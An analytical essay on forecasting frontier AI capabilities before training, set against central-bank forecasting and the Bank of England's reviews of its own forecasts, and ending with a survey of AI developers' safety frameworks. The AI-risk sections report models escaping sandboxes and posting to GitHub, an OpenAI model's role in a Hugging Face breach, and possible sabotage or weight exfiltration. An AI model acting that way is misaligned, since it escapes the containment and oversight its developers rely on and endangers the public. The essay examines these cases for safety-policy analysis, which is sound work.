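# How AI developers should forecast their own models' capabilities before training

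## Why capability forecasts are made before training, and what central banks do with theirs

A capability forecast predicts what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models have a commercial reason to want one, since a large model is expensive and they would like to know what they will get for the money. They also have a safety reason, because a model that is likely to be able to break into well-defended computer networks, or to do AI research with little human help, needs stronger protections than the one before it. The main concern here is forecasting dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control.

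Central banks also have to forecast, because they set interest rates now for an economy that will respond later. Many publish their forecasts, so their errors are on the public record. This makes them a natural but imperfect comparison for AI developers.

### From training run to release

A training run is the computation that produces a new model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers track this stage with a number called pretraining loss, which is high when the model assigns little probability to the words that come next and falls as its predictions improve. Next comes post-training, which is largely reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at a task so that the model makes more of them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer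 of the AI company Anthropic, explains that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so a good forecast of loss leaves much of what the finished model will do unknown.

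OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with the model reaching the public only in the last stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it closely monitors the model's behaviour and tests its alignment, meaning how reliably that behaviour follows the developer's intentions.

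Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to protections. Each level is called a capability threshold, and each specific promise, such as to test, secure, restrict or delay a model, is called a safety commitment. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

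In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to be designated Critical, which obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards.

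The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared calls for safeguards on a model with a Critical capability even during development, whatever the plans for release. A developer that discovers such a capability by testing the model has already been developing that model for some time.

### Why testing a finished model can come too late

METR has argued that testing for safety just before release is poorly suited to AI, because a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on its developer's own computers. Testing just before sale makes sense for most products, such as cars and drugs, because the danger falls mainly on the customer.

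The clearest case is theft, which can happen before release and which pre-release testing does not prevent. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model without any of the filters and monitoring that the developer had planned for its customers. Employees may also misuse a model in secret. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to machines outside the company, which METR thinks could happen even during training.

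METR also points out that a developer can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it, but stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. The developer could delete them, but it would lose what it had spent on the run. Its last chance to avoid the risk fairly cheaply is therefore before training starts.

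METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, because it can catch harms from outside users, but objects only to treating it as sufficient.

Two incidents at OpenAI have since given the argument some empirical support. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model it deactivated after a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that, a day before announcing its part in that breach, the company had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), judged that the Hugging Face breach did minimal economic damage, but thought that a more capable and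 equally misaligned group of AI agents could have done catastrophic harm.

Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, wrote for the research group Epoch AI that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had led the group to expect frontier models to be capable of this kind of attack. If so, better capability forecasts would not have been enough, because someone also had to act on them by containing the models.

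Securing a model's weights and improving its alignment take time, which is the remaining reason to forecast capabilities before training. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to do this work. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation than it had at the time, so it moved the start from November to January. No incident had prompted the change. Six weeks is a minimum for such work, because it covers only what was still unfinished in November, and Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to.

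Deciding whether to delay an expensive training run to improve security depends on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. A company has little reason to delay the run unless it expects the new model to be more dangerous than the old one.

### Forecasts and evaluations

An evaluation tests an existing model on tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Forecasters predict a model's capabilities before it exists, so they have to reason from how earlier models performed, how small experimental models improve as they get bigger, and what the developer plans to change this time.

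Suppose a developer is about to start a training run in January, and its forecasters estimate a 70 per cent chance that the finished model will solve more than half the tasks in a hacking test (these numbers are invented). In June, evaluators give the finished model the test, and it solves 58 per cent of the tasks. The developer can act on the January forecast before spending anything on the run. The June evaluation is far better evidence about the model, but it comes after the weights exist and could be stolen.

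Evaluations can also be wrong. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, so a large part of evaluation is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Forecasting a model's score with modest elicitation is different from forecasting the most that anyone could get out of it, and the second forecast is the one that matters for safety.

Developers also test models partway through training. These tests evaluate the unfinished model, so any conclusion about the finished one is still a forecast, though the forecaster has less to guess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation at this stage, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then the developer has normally finished pretraining and has weights worth protecting.

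METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and that they try to predict what future models will be able to do. It also recommends that they avoid building any model their protections could not safely handle, which they can only do by forecasting.

### How a central bank uses forecasts

An inflation-targeting central bank tries to keep inflation near a stated rate, often 2 per cent a year. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When it raises that rate, borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect.

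An interest rate change takes time to work through the economy, and conditions change in the meantime. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) quotes the former Bundesbank president Axel Weber, who gives "substantial and variable lags" as the reason a central bank cannot influence current inflation. Policymakers therefore need a forecast so they can set the rate according to where they think inflation is heading.

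In most central banks, staff prepare an economic forecast and present it to the committee that sets interest rates. At the US Federal Reserve, they do this before each of the committee's eight scheduled meetings a year, and the members use the staff forecast in making their own. The staff follow thousands of data series, run several economic models, and then adjust the results by judgment where they think the models have left something out. They also have to estimate some current conditions, because official statistics arrive late and are later revised.

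Central banks make forecasts for practical uses rather than for accuracy itself. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a commentary on Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England, Coroneo (2025) describes forecasts as tools for managing inflation risks. Central banks also use them to communicate. The four that Binder and Sekkel surveyed (the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada) all publish forecasts four times a year, partly because firms and households that know what the bank expects may set their prices and wages accordingly.

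Future inflation depends partly on future interest rates, which the central bank itself will set. Its forecasters therefore assume a path for the rate and work out what inflation would be if the rate followed it. An input that forecasters take as given in this way is called a conditioning assumption. Suppose, using invented figures, that the staff forecast inflation of 3 per cent in two years' time if the rate stays at 4 per cent. The committee wants lower inflation, so it raises the rate to 5 per cent, and inflation comes out at 2 per cent. This outcome does not show that the forecast was wrong, because the rate did not stay at 4 per cent.

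Central banks choose the interest rate path for their forecasts in different ways. The simplest is to hold the rate constant, which Coroneo thinks is least realistic in times of economic distress, when the forecast matters most. The European Central Bank uses the path that financial markets expect, as does the Bank of England for its main forecast. Markets can be badly wrong. In 2010 and 2011 they expected rises in the British rate that never came. The Bank of Canada uses its own path, and members of the Federal Reserve's committee each base their forecast on the policy they consider appropriate. These approaches are more coherent, but the public may take the published path for a promise. It is less clear how much the choice affects accuracy. Binder and Sekkel cite a study by Malte Knüppel and Guido Schultefrankenfeld in which it made little difference to the accuracy of the Bank of England's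 forecasts.

An AI developer's forecast also has conditioning assumptions, such as how much computation the training run will use and what kind of post-training will follow it.

### The parallel and two differences

A central bank sets a rate well before inflation responds to it, and an AI developer must start building protections before it has a model to test. Both also rely on models of the world that they know to be unreliable. Coroneo writes that economic forecasts fail because relationships in the economy change, unforeseeable shocks hit it, and data arrive late. At least the first reason applies quite strongly to AI, as the recent record of pretraining loss shows.

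Forecasting too high or too low can do harm in both fields. A central bank that underestimates inflation may leave interest rates too low and let prices rise too fast, while one that overestimates it may slow the economy unnecessarily. A developer that underestimates its next model may end up with a model it cannot protect from theft. One that overestimates it loses time to competitors, and Amodei described even a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two errors need not be equally bad. A stolen model that can attack well-protected networks would mostly harm people outside the company, whereas an unnecessary delay mostly hurts the company itself.

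Developers differ from central banks in two basic ways. The first is that a developer causes the outcome it forecasts. A central bank influences inflation, but so do millions of firms and households, foreign governments and the weather. The developer decides how much computation to use, what data to train on, how to conduct post-training, and whether to go ahead at all. Knowing its own plans gives it an advantage in forecasting. Coroneo reports research suggesting that the Federal Reserve forecast inflation better than private forecasters partly because it was more certain of its own intentions. But the developer's control also makes its forecast harder to check. If it expects a dangerous capability and changes the run to avoid it, nobody will find out whether the original forecast was right. Central banks have this problem too, as the interest rate example shows, but a developer can also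 cancel the run, which leaves no outcome to compare with the forecast. The developer's control is also incomplete, because it chooses what goes into a run but still has to predict which skills will result.

The other difference is that a developer has few past forecasts to learn from. A central bank that publishes forecasts four times a year accumulates forty rounds in a decade, each covering several quantities, and can eventually compare them with official statistics. AI developers train frontier models far less often. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that the loss record OpenAI published in November 2026 covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. A developer can learn about its forecasting from such results only where it wrote down beforehand what it expected.

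The 13 models also do not follow a single trend. In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measure loss as log-perplexity on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February, roughly seven times as fast. If the change lasts, it is what economists call a structural break, a lasting shift in the relationships behind a forecast that makes older data misleading. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which is a reason to expect more such shifts. A forecaster at OpenAI who no longer trusted the older trend could use only the models since February.

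## How the Bank of England reviewed its own forecasts

Central banks have also had to deal with structural breaks, and the Bank of England has kept an unusually full public record of how it responded. It published four reviews of its forecasts between 2012 and 2026. Outside economists wrote two, an internal evaluation unit wrote one, and the Bank's staff wrote the latest.

The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate and aims for inflation of 2 per cent. Its published forecasts cover inflation, growth and unemployment for the next three years. Staff draft them, and committee members help to shape them. A separate board, the Court of Directors, oversees the Bank's performance and commissioned the first three reviews.

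### The Stockton review, 2012

Forecasts were poor for several years after the 2008 financial crisis. City AM reported in *Bank told forecasts are flawed* that most outside economists had expected inflation of nearly 2 per cent, but it reached 3.5 per cent in January 2010. The committee blamed "temporary factors" such as oil and food prices.

In May 2012 the Court commissioned three independent reviews of the Bank's work (Bank of England, 2013). David Stockton, a former director of research at the US Federal Reserve, led the review of forecasting and reported that November. According to Central Banking's *Stockton review finds Bank of England's forecasting ability wanting*, he found that the committee had forecast noticeably worse than before the crisis and slightly worse than outsiders. Its forecasts were also biased, usually predicting too much growth and too little inflation.

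Forecasters whose errors keep falling in the same direction have reason to doubt their picture of the economy. Stockton thought the committee had not examined its own forecasting record closely enough. Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability* reported that Stockton criticised the lack of systematic, quantitative analysis of the errors and set out 21 options for change, such as encouraging staff to be more assertive and challenge the Bank's "house view". Stockton also warned, as quoted in City AM, that the committee's standard explanations could become a "catechism of forecast errors".

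The Bank replied that it already analysed past performance but should do more. In March 2013 it said it was inclined to act on almost all of the 71 recommendations and options in the three reviews, and promised to make its forecast process more transparent and give more attention to alternative policies. Its staff evaluated the forecasts more fully in *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*. The Bank's 2013 speech *Forecast errors* conceded that some errors are inevitable but that some forecasts could still be improved.

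### The statistical evaluation of 2015

In September 2014 the Bank of England's Court asked for a better basis for judging the Bank's forecasts. It gave the job to the Bank's new Independent Evaluation Office, which reports directly to the Court's chairman and works independently of the forecasters. The resulting report, *Evaluating forecast performance* (2015), covered eleven economic variables from 1997 to 2014. James Mitchell, a professor of forecasting at Warwick Business School, checked the methods.

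Many of the forecasts did well. Over this longer period, the evaluators found no statistically significant bias in the growth or inflation forecasts. The Bank's one-year inflation forecasts were typically at least as accurate as those of most private forecasters in the sample. Its unemployment forecasts were the weakest of the eleven and were usually too high. A simple statistical rule would have done better over the whole period, though much of that gap came from large errors before 2001.

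The evaluators also noticed that, in the forecasts for two years ahead, growth clustered around 3 per cent, the average before the crisis, and inflation clustered around the target or a little below it. Committee members seemed to expect the economy to return to normal within two years, whatever had just happened to it. The evaluators thought this was consistent with "a tendency to assume too little persistence of economic shocks", but warned that they had few observations. They also found that the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes widening into the future, had tended to understate the chance of especially high inflation, particularly since 2007.

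They recommended that the Bank learn more from other forecasters and statistical models, monitor its errors more systematically, challenge its conventions, and give more help to other parts of the Bank that used the forecasts. When the office followed up in 2018, it was satisfied that the Bank had adopted all four recommendations. But according to the Bank's later note on *Evaluating forecast performance*, only some committee members found the new statistical models helpful, and staff had not built them into the forecast process as a way to challenge the forecasts. The committee had held no formal meetings with outside academics for a couple of years. The office could not tell whether the changes had improved the forecasts, because little time had passed and the economy had suffered a large shock in the summer of 2016.

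### The inflation surge

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of that year and return to 2 per cent by the end of 2023. Inflation instead peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts this peak more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021.

Some causes of the error were outside the Bank's control. Supply chains had not recovered from the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 drove up energy and food prices. The forecast took gas prices from financial markets, and by the third quarter of 2022 its assumed price was 77 per cent below the actual one. Markets had also expected the Bank to raise its interest rate by less than half a percentage point. The Bank raised it by more than five points, which would have lowered inflation and so reduced the error.

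### The Bernanke review, 2024

The Court commissioned another outside review in May 2023 and chose Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to lead it. Under its terms of reference, the review was to consider how the Bank should forecast in times of high uncertainty and structural change. It was to look forward and not be "an ex-post review of policy decisions".

*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) drew on about 60 interviews with individuals and small groups and on three weeks spent inside the Bank. With special permission, Bernanke also sat in on the meetings where the committee set the interest rate. The review compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks and of private forecasters.

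The table gives the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts made one year ahead, in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more than in a simple average. Hypothetical errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have a simple average of 2 but a root mean squared error of about 2.4.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
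| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Average of private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The shocks did not hit the central banks' economies equally, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The private forecasters are a fairer comparison because they were predicting the same British inflation rate as the Bank. Their errors and the Bank's were almost the same each quarter, with a correlation of 0.97. Bernanke concluded that there was little basis for singling the Bank out, and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years.

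Bernanke criticised the Bank's tools much more strongly. Some key software was out of date, staff often had to move results between models by hand, and the main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff had little capacity to run alternative forecasts or learn from their errors. Bernanke advised the Bank to repair this infrastructure before making large changes to policymaking.

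Bernanke also warned about two habits. Staff started each forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments for new data. This is usually sensible, but it can make forecasters slow to recognize that the economy has changed. Staff and committee members also used judgment to adjust the models' results, sometimes without a compelling reason or a later check. Bernanke thought that judgment should remain central to forecasting, but that if a model keeps needing correction, the model or the forecasters' view of the economy may be flawed.

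Recommendation 5 of 12 was meant to counter both habits. It would make staff responsible for pointing out significant errors and their sources, particularly those that did not come from wrong conditioning assumptions. Staff would also meet routinely with committee members to consider whether the errors warranted a distinct change in the models or assumptions instead of another small adjustment.

Recommendations 7 and 8 concerned scenarios, forecasts that start from different assumptions. Bernanke wanted the committee to use them regularly when setting policy and to publish a selection. The Bank's experience in November 2022 shows why they can help. It forecast a long recession that never came, in large part because it had to assume the high interest rates that markets then expected, though the committee probably expected lower ones. The Bank had also published a forecast with a constant interest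 rate, so the governor could point out that this one showed a much shallower recession.

Recommendation 11 was to abolish the fan charts. Bernanke found that committee members adjusted the width and tilt of the charts with little or no explicit quantitative basis, and that the public paid little attention to the charts. The Bank could instead publish its record of forecast errors, an analysis of recent errors and any steps it had taken to correct their causes.

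In its response, published the same day, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It planned a "state-of-the-art" evaluation of forecast errors and a process to make sure that the results led to better models. The Bank agreed that fan charts had not worked well for telling the public about risks, but wanted to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace them.

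### The critics and the Bank's defence

Some critics thought the review had avoided the main questions of why the Bank had misjudged inflation so badly and whether it had set interest rates wrongly as a result. The terms of reference largely ruled out the question about interest rates. Bernanke did compare rates across the seven central banks, and found that in hindsight all had been slow to raise them, though the Bank had started earlier than most. But he offered this comparison only as an illustration and drew no conclusion about whether the decisions were right.

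Others thought the Bank's real problem was economic judgment. *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*, published on the Economics Observatory website, argued that the review had left out some important issues. In this account, the Bank wrongly treated the surge in inflation as temporary, probably because it had too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that firms and households will keep believing that inflation will return to target. If they stop believing it, workers ask for higher pay and firms raise prices in advance, which keeps inflation high.

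Bernanke had discussed this problem in his review. He explained that COMPASS assumes the public fully trusts the central bank to reach its target, so inflation in the model always returns to 2 per cent eventually. He recommended that a new framework drop the assumption that long-term expectations are always well anchored. But he treated this as a matter for future models and did not examine why the committee had continued to rely on the assumption.

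While the review was still under way, the consultancy Cebr made a related complaint in *Bank of England review into forecast failings must focus on the people* (2023). It called the focus on models and processes "misguided", arguing that the committee's failings were not purely technical. Exante Data, in *The Bernanke Review*, noted that the Bank's errors were serially correlated, meaning that an error in one forecast tended to be followed by a similar error in the next. Such a pattern is harder to blame on bad luck than a single large error. Exante Data also defended the fan charts, because building them makes a committee weigh the risks one by one.

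Stockton had found similar faults in 2012. Bernanke acknowledges in the notes to his review that Stockton had already warned about forecasts that change only by small steps, recommended publishing scenarios and raised similar points about the career incentives of staff. The Bank had tried some of the right remedies but had not kept them going. It published alternative forecasts twice in 2015 in response to Stockton, a practice Bernanke describes as brief. A few interviewees also told Bernanke that staff used to organise "forecast challenge" meetings to air other views.

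The Bank of England defended its record by citing Bernanke's comparisons with other forecasters. It argued that its approach had worked well for much of the time since 1997, while shocks to inflation were small, and that large global shocks had since shown the approach's limits.

Bernanke had suggested a way to test part of this disagreement. If the forecast errors came mostly from unpredictable events, such as jumps in energy prices, groupthink at the Bank was probably not the problem. If they came from the Bank's repeated failures to correct its models or judgments, it might need to listen more to people who disagreed.

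### The first Forecast Evaluation Report, 2026

In January 2026 the Bank's staff published a report with some evidence on that question. They wrote it in response to Bernanke's fifth recommendation, and it covers forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment made between February 2015 and August 2025. The staff were judging their own institution's work, but they published their data and code so that outsiders could check the results.

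Staff found that the root mean squared error of the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts had risen from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. To judge whether the Bank was at fault, they compared its forecasts with simple or outside forecasts of inflation. Outside forecasters' errors were about 10 per cent larger than the Bank's at one year ahead and about the same at two and three years. In a separate evaluation, Coroneo found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks.

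Staff also compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with those of a simple equation that used only past inflation. The equation's errors were about 20 per cent larger than the Bank's at one year ahead, but no larger at two or three years, when interest rates have much of their effect. For unemployment, the same kind of equation was more accurate than the Bank at one year ahead. The Bank had also continued to predict too much unemployment on average, a bias the evaluators had found in 2015. Changes to the government's pandemic job-support scheme explain part of this error.

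The staff then looked for the causes of the 2022 miss. The error in the August 2021 forecast peaked at 8.2 percentage points. About half of the error disappeared when they reran the forecast with actual energy prices. They used an improved model from 2025, so the result does not show how much better the Bank would have done in 2021 if it had known only the prices. Higher world export prices explained nearly one more point under the Bank's usual assumptions, and perhaps a further two because these prices fed into British inflation faster and more fully than the Bank assumed. The extra two points came from both an unforeseen event and a mistaken belief about how the economy would respond to it.

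The errors after the peak are harder to excuse, because wrong conditioning assumptions explain little of them. For forecasts made since August 2021, inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 points higher than predicted, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in several of these forecasts, which should have made inflation lower than predicted. Bank staff think a likely cause is that workers sought higher pay to make up for higher prices, which added to inflation. They also think that firms and workers may have made more lasting changes to how they set prices and wages.

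These later errors give the critics some support. The evaluators had warned in 2015 that the Bank might expect shocks to fade too quickly, and after 2021 it underestimated how long a much larger shock would last. However, the simple equation's forecasts were also far too low after the pandemic, and the committee's own allowances for persistent inflation reduced the errors on average, so it is hard to say that a different committee would have done much better. The similarity to outside forecasts doesn't show that the errors were unavoidable, because other economists may have shared the Bank's mistaken beliefs. An AI developer and its rivals could likewise all underestimate the next generation of models, and their agreement would not make those models safer.

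Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, wrote in the foreword that the committee should be judged on whether it sets good policy to meet the inflation target, and that forecasts are only a means to that end. The staff added that their findings did not imply the committee had set interest rates wrongly, given what it knew at the time. The report therefore leaves open whether the committee set rates correctly, a question that had frustrated critics of Bernanke's review.

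By then the Bank had already improved how COMPASS handles energy, built a new model of global export prices, and updated its policy tools to reflect evidence that interest rates now affect the economy faster. Staff were reviewing the economy's productive capacity more than once a year and giving the committee scenarios more systematically. In 2025 the Bank used some of these scenarios to explore what would happen if inflation persisted. The published forecast had also lost some of its authority, because only a majority of the committee now has to consider it a reasonable baseline, whereas it used to represent the members' "best collective judgement".

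The Bank had yet to produce better models of the labour market, the link between wages and prices, and inflation expectations. Its staff plan further evaluation reports and have built software that repeats the statistical tests as new data arrive. This should make the evaluations easier to keep up than the scenarios and outside meetings that lapsed after the earlier reviews, though the committee will still have to act on the results.

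## What safety frameworks and laws require developers to forecast

AI developers have few duties that would produce a record like the years of published forecasts that the Bank of England's reviewers examined. Among the main company frameworks and laws, only the European Union's code of practice clearly requires a developer to estimate when it will have models more dangerous than its current ones. The code doesn't require anyone to compare that estimate with what happened. Company frameworks mostly use prediction indirectly, for example as one way of meeting a capability threshold.

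### How Anthropic's policy moved away from forecasting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Keeping that commitment depended on some prediction of a model's capabilities before training.

An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold, according to the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic measured such gaps in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the buffer was wide enough, the company could train a somewhat larger model and expect it to stay below the threshold.

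In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and instead required its evaluators to estimate informally how more computation and further research would change a model's capabilities and its scores on the same tests. They had to repeat their full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had built up. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to set a buffer's size confidently. That was probably true, but outsiders can check an informal estimate less easily than a number.

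The current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains neither the buffer nor the informal estimates, and it does not require Anthropic to forecast a model's capabilities before training. The larger change came in February, when the company rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Because Anthropic no longer promises to stop short of a threshold, it has less need to know in advance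 when it will reach one.

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering the models that exist on a given date. In each report, the company must discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds and how it will keep monitoring the risks. It must also review changes to its protections, decisions to use new models internally and safety goals it failed to meet. It isn't required to review its earlier predictions about capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as one limitation of the company's case about misaligned models. A forecast made before training would have to address that possibility directly.

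### Where Anthropic still has to predict

Two parts of Anthropic's current policy depend on forecasts. One is a commitment that applies if Anthropic has built or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development as needed until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Applying this rule always requires forecasting competitors' models, and applying it before Anthropic's own model exists requires forecasting that model too. The policy contains no method for either forecast.

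The other is the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The company defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling that it will "observe or expect", so an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

The policy counts progress as doubled when a developer makes two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because these gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress means effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed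 without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress also comes from using more computation, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the true figure might now be about ten times, because each further improvement is harder to find, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

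Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 after a question about what should count. The company decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed the same, since that trend might continue. The decision makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it makes the threshold harder to apply, because Anthropic has to judge both what progress would have been without AI and what it will be later.

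### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has already disclosed that it met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents that the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred before. It disclosed that it had met the threshold on 10 November.

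The day before that last filing, Anthropic published the safety documentation for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced the improved models. A safety decision based on the scores therefore comes late. The evidence from existing models was also too close to the threshold to show whether it had been crossed. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had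 already crossed the threshold by mid-July, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed then. Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence, concluded in early November that it had.

But Anthropic published only the conclusion of its forecast. The filing does not state which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. According to Zinner, METR listed forecasts of measurements for future models among the material it could not share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a fair reason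 for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the forecast now or check it against results later. The Bank of England's staff, by contrast, published the data and code behind their evaluation.

It is also unclear whether the determination triggers the policy's main outside check. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. A finding about models that do not yet exist may not count, since no particular model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic has also promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but that review does not cover substantive outcomes, so a bad forecast could pass it.

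Anthropic is more open about predictions of its own safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method that would find ways around its misuse filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding such workarounds. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" in meeting it, and explained how it would judge success. It reported finishing on 6 October. A capability forecast would need roughly the same elements of a date, a stated outcome and a published result.

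### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its thresholds on the capabilities a model shows in tests during development and before release. OpenAI closely monitors three areas, including AI self-improvement, and each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

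OpenAI tries to gain time without relying on a forecast by treating its lower self-improvement threshold, High, as a warning about the higher one, Critical. A model reaches High when its help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI takes this as a sign that AI may be starting to speed up its own development, and says that by then it should have made significant progress on the protections Critical would require.

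A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two indicators. OpenAI's leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. Its lagging indicator is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. The lagging indicator is far more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. Even the leading indicator describes a model that OpenAI already has, so it gives advance warning of faster research but not of the model itself.

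OpenAI was more explicit about forecasting in its first framework, a trial version published in December 2023. It said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safety and security measures.

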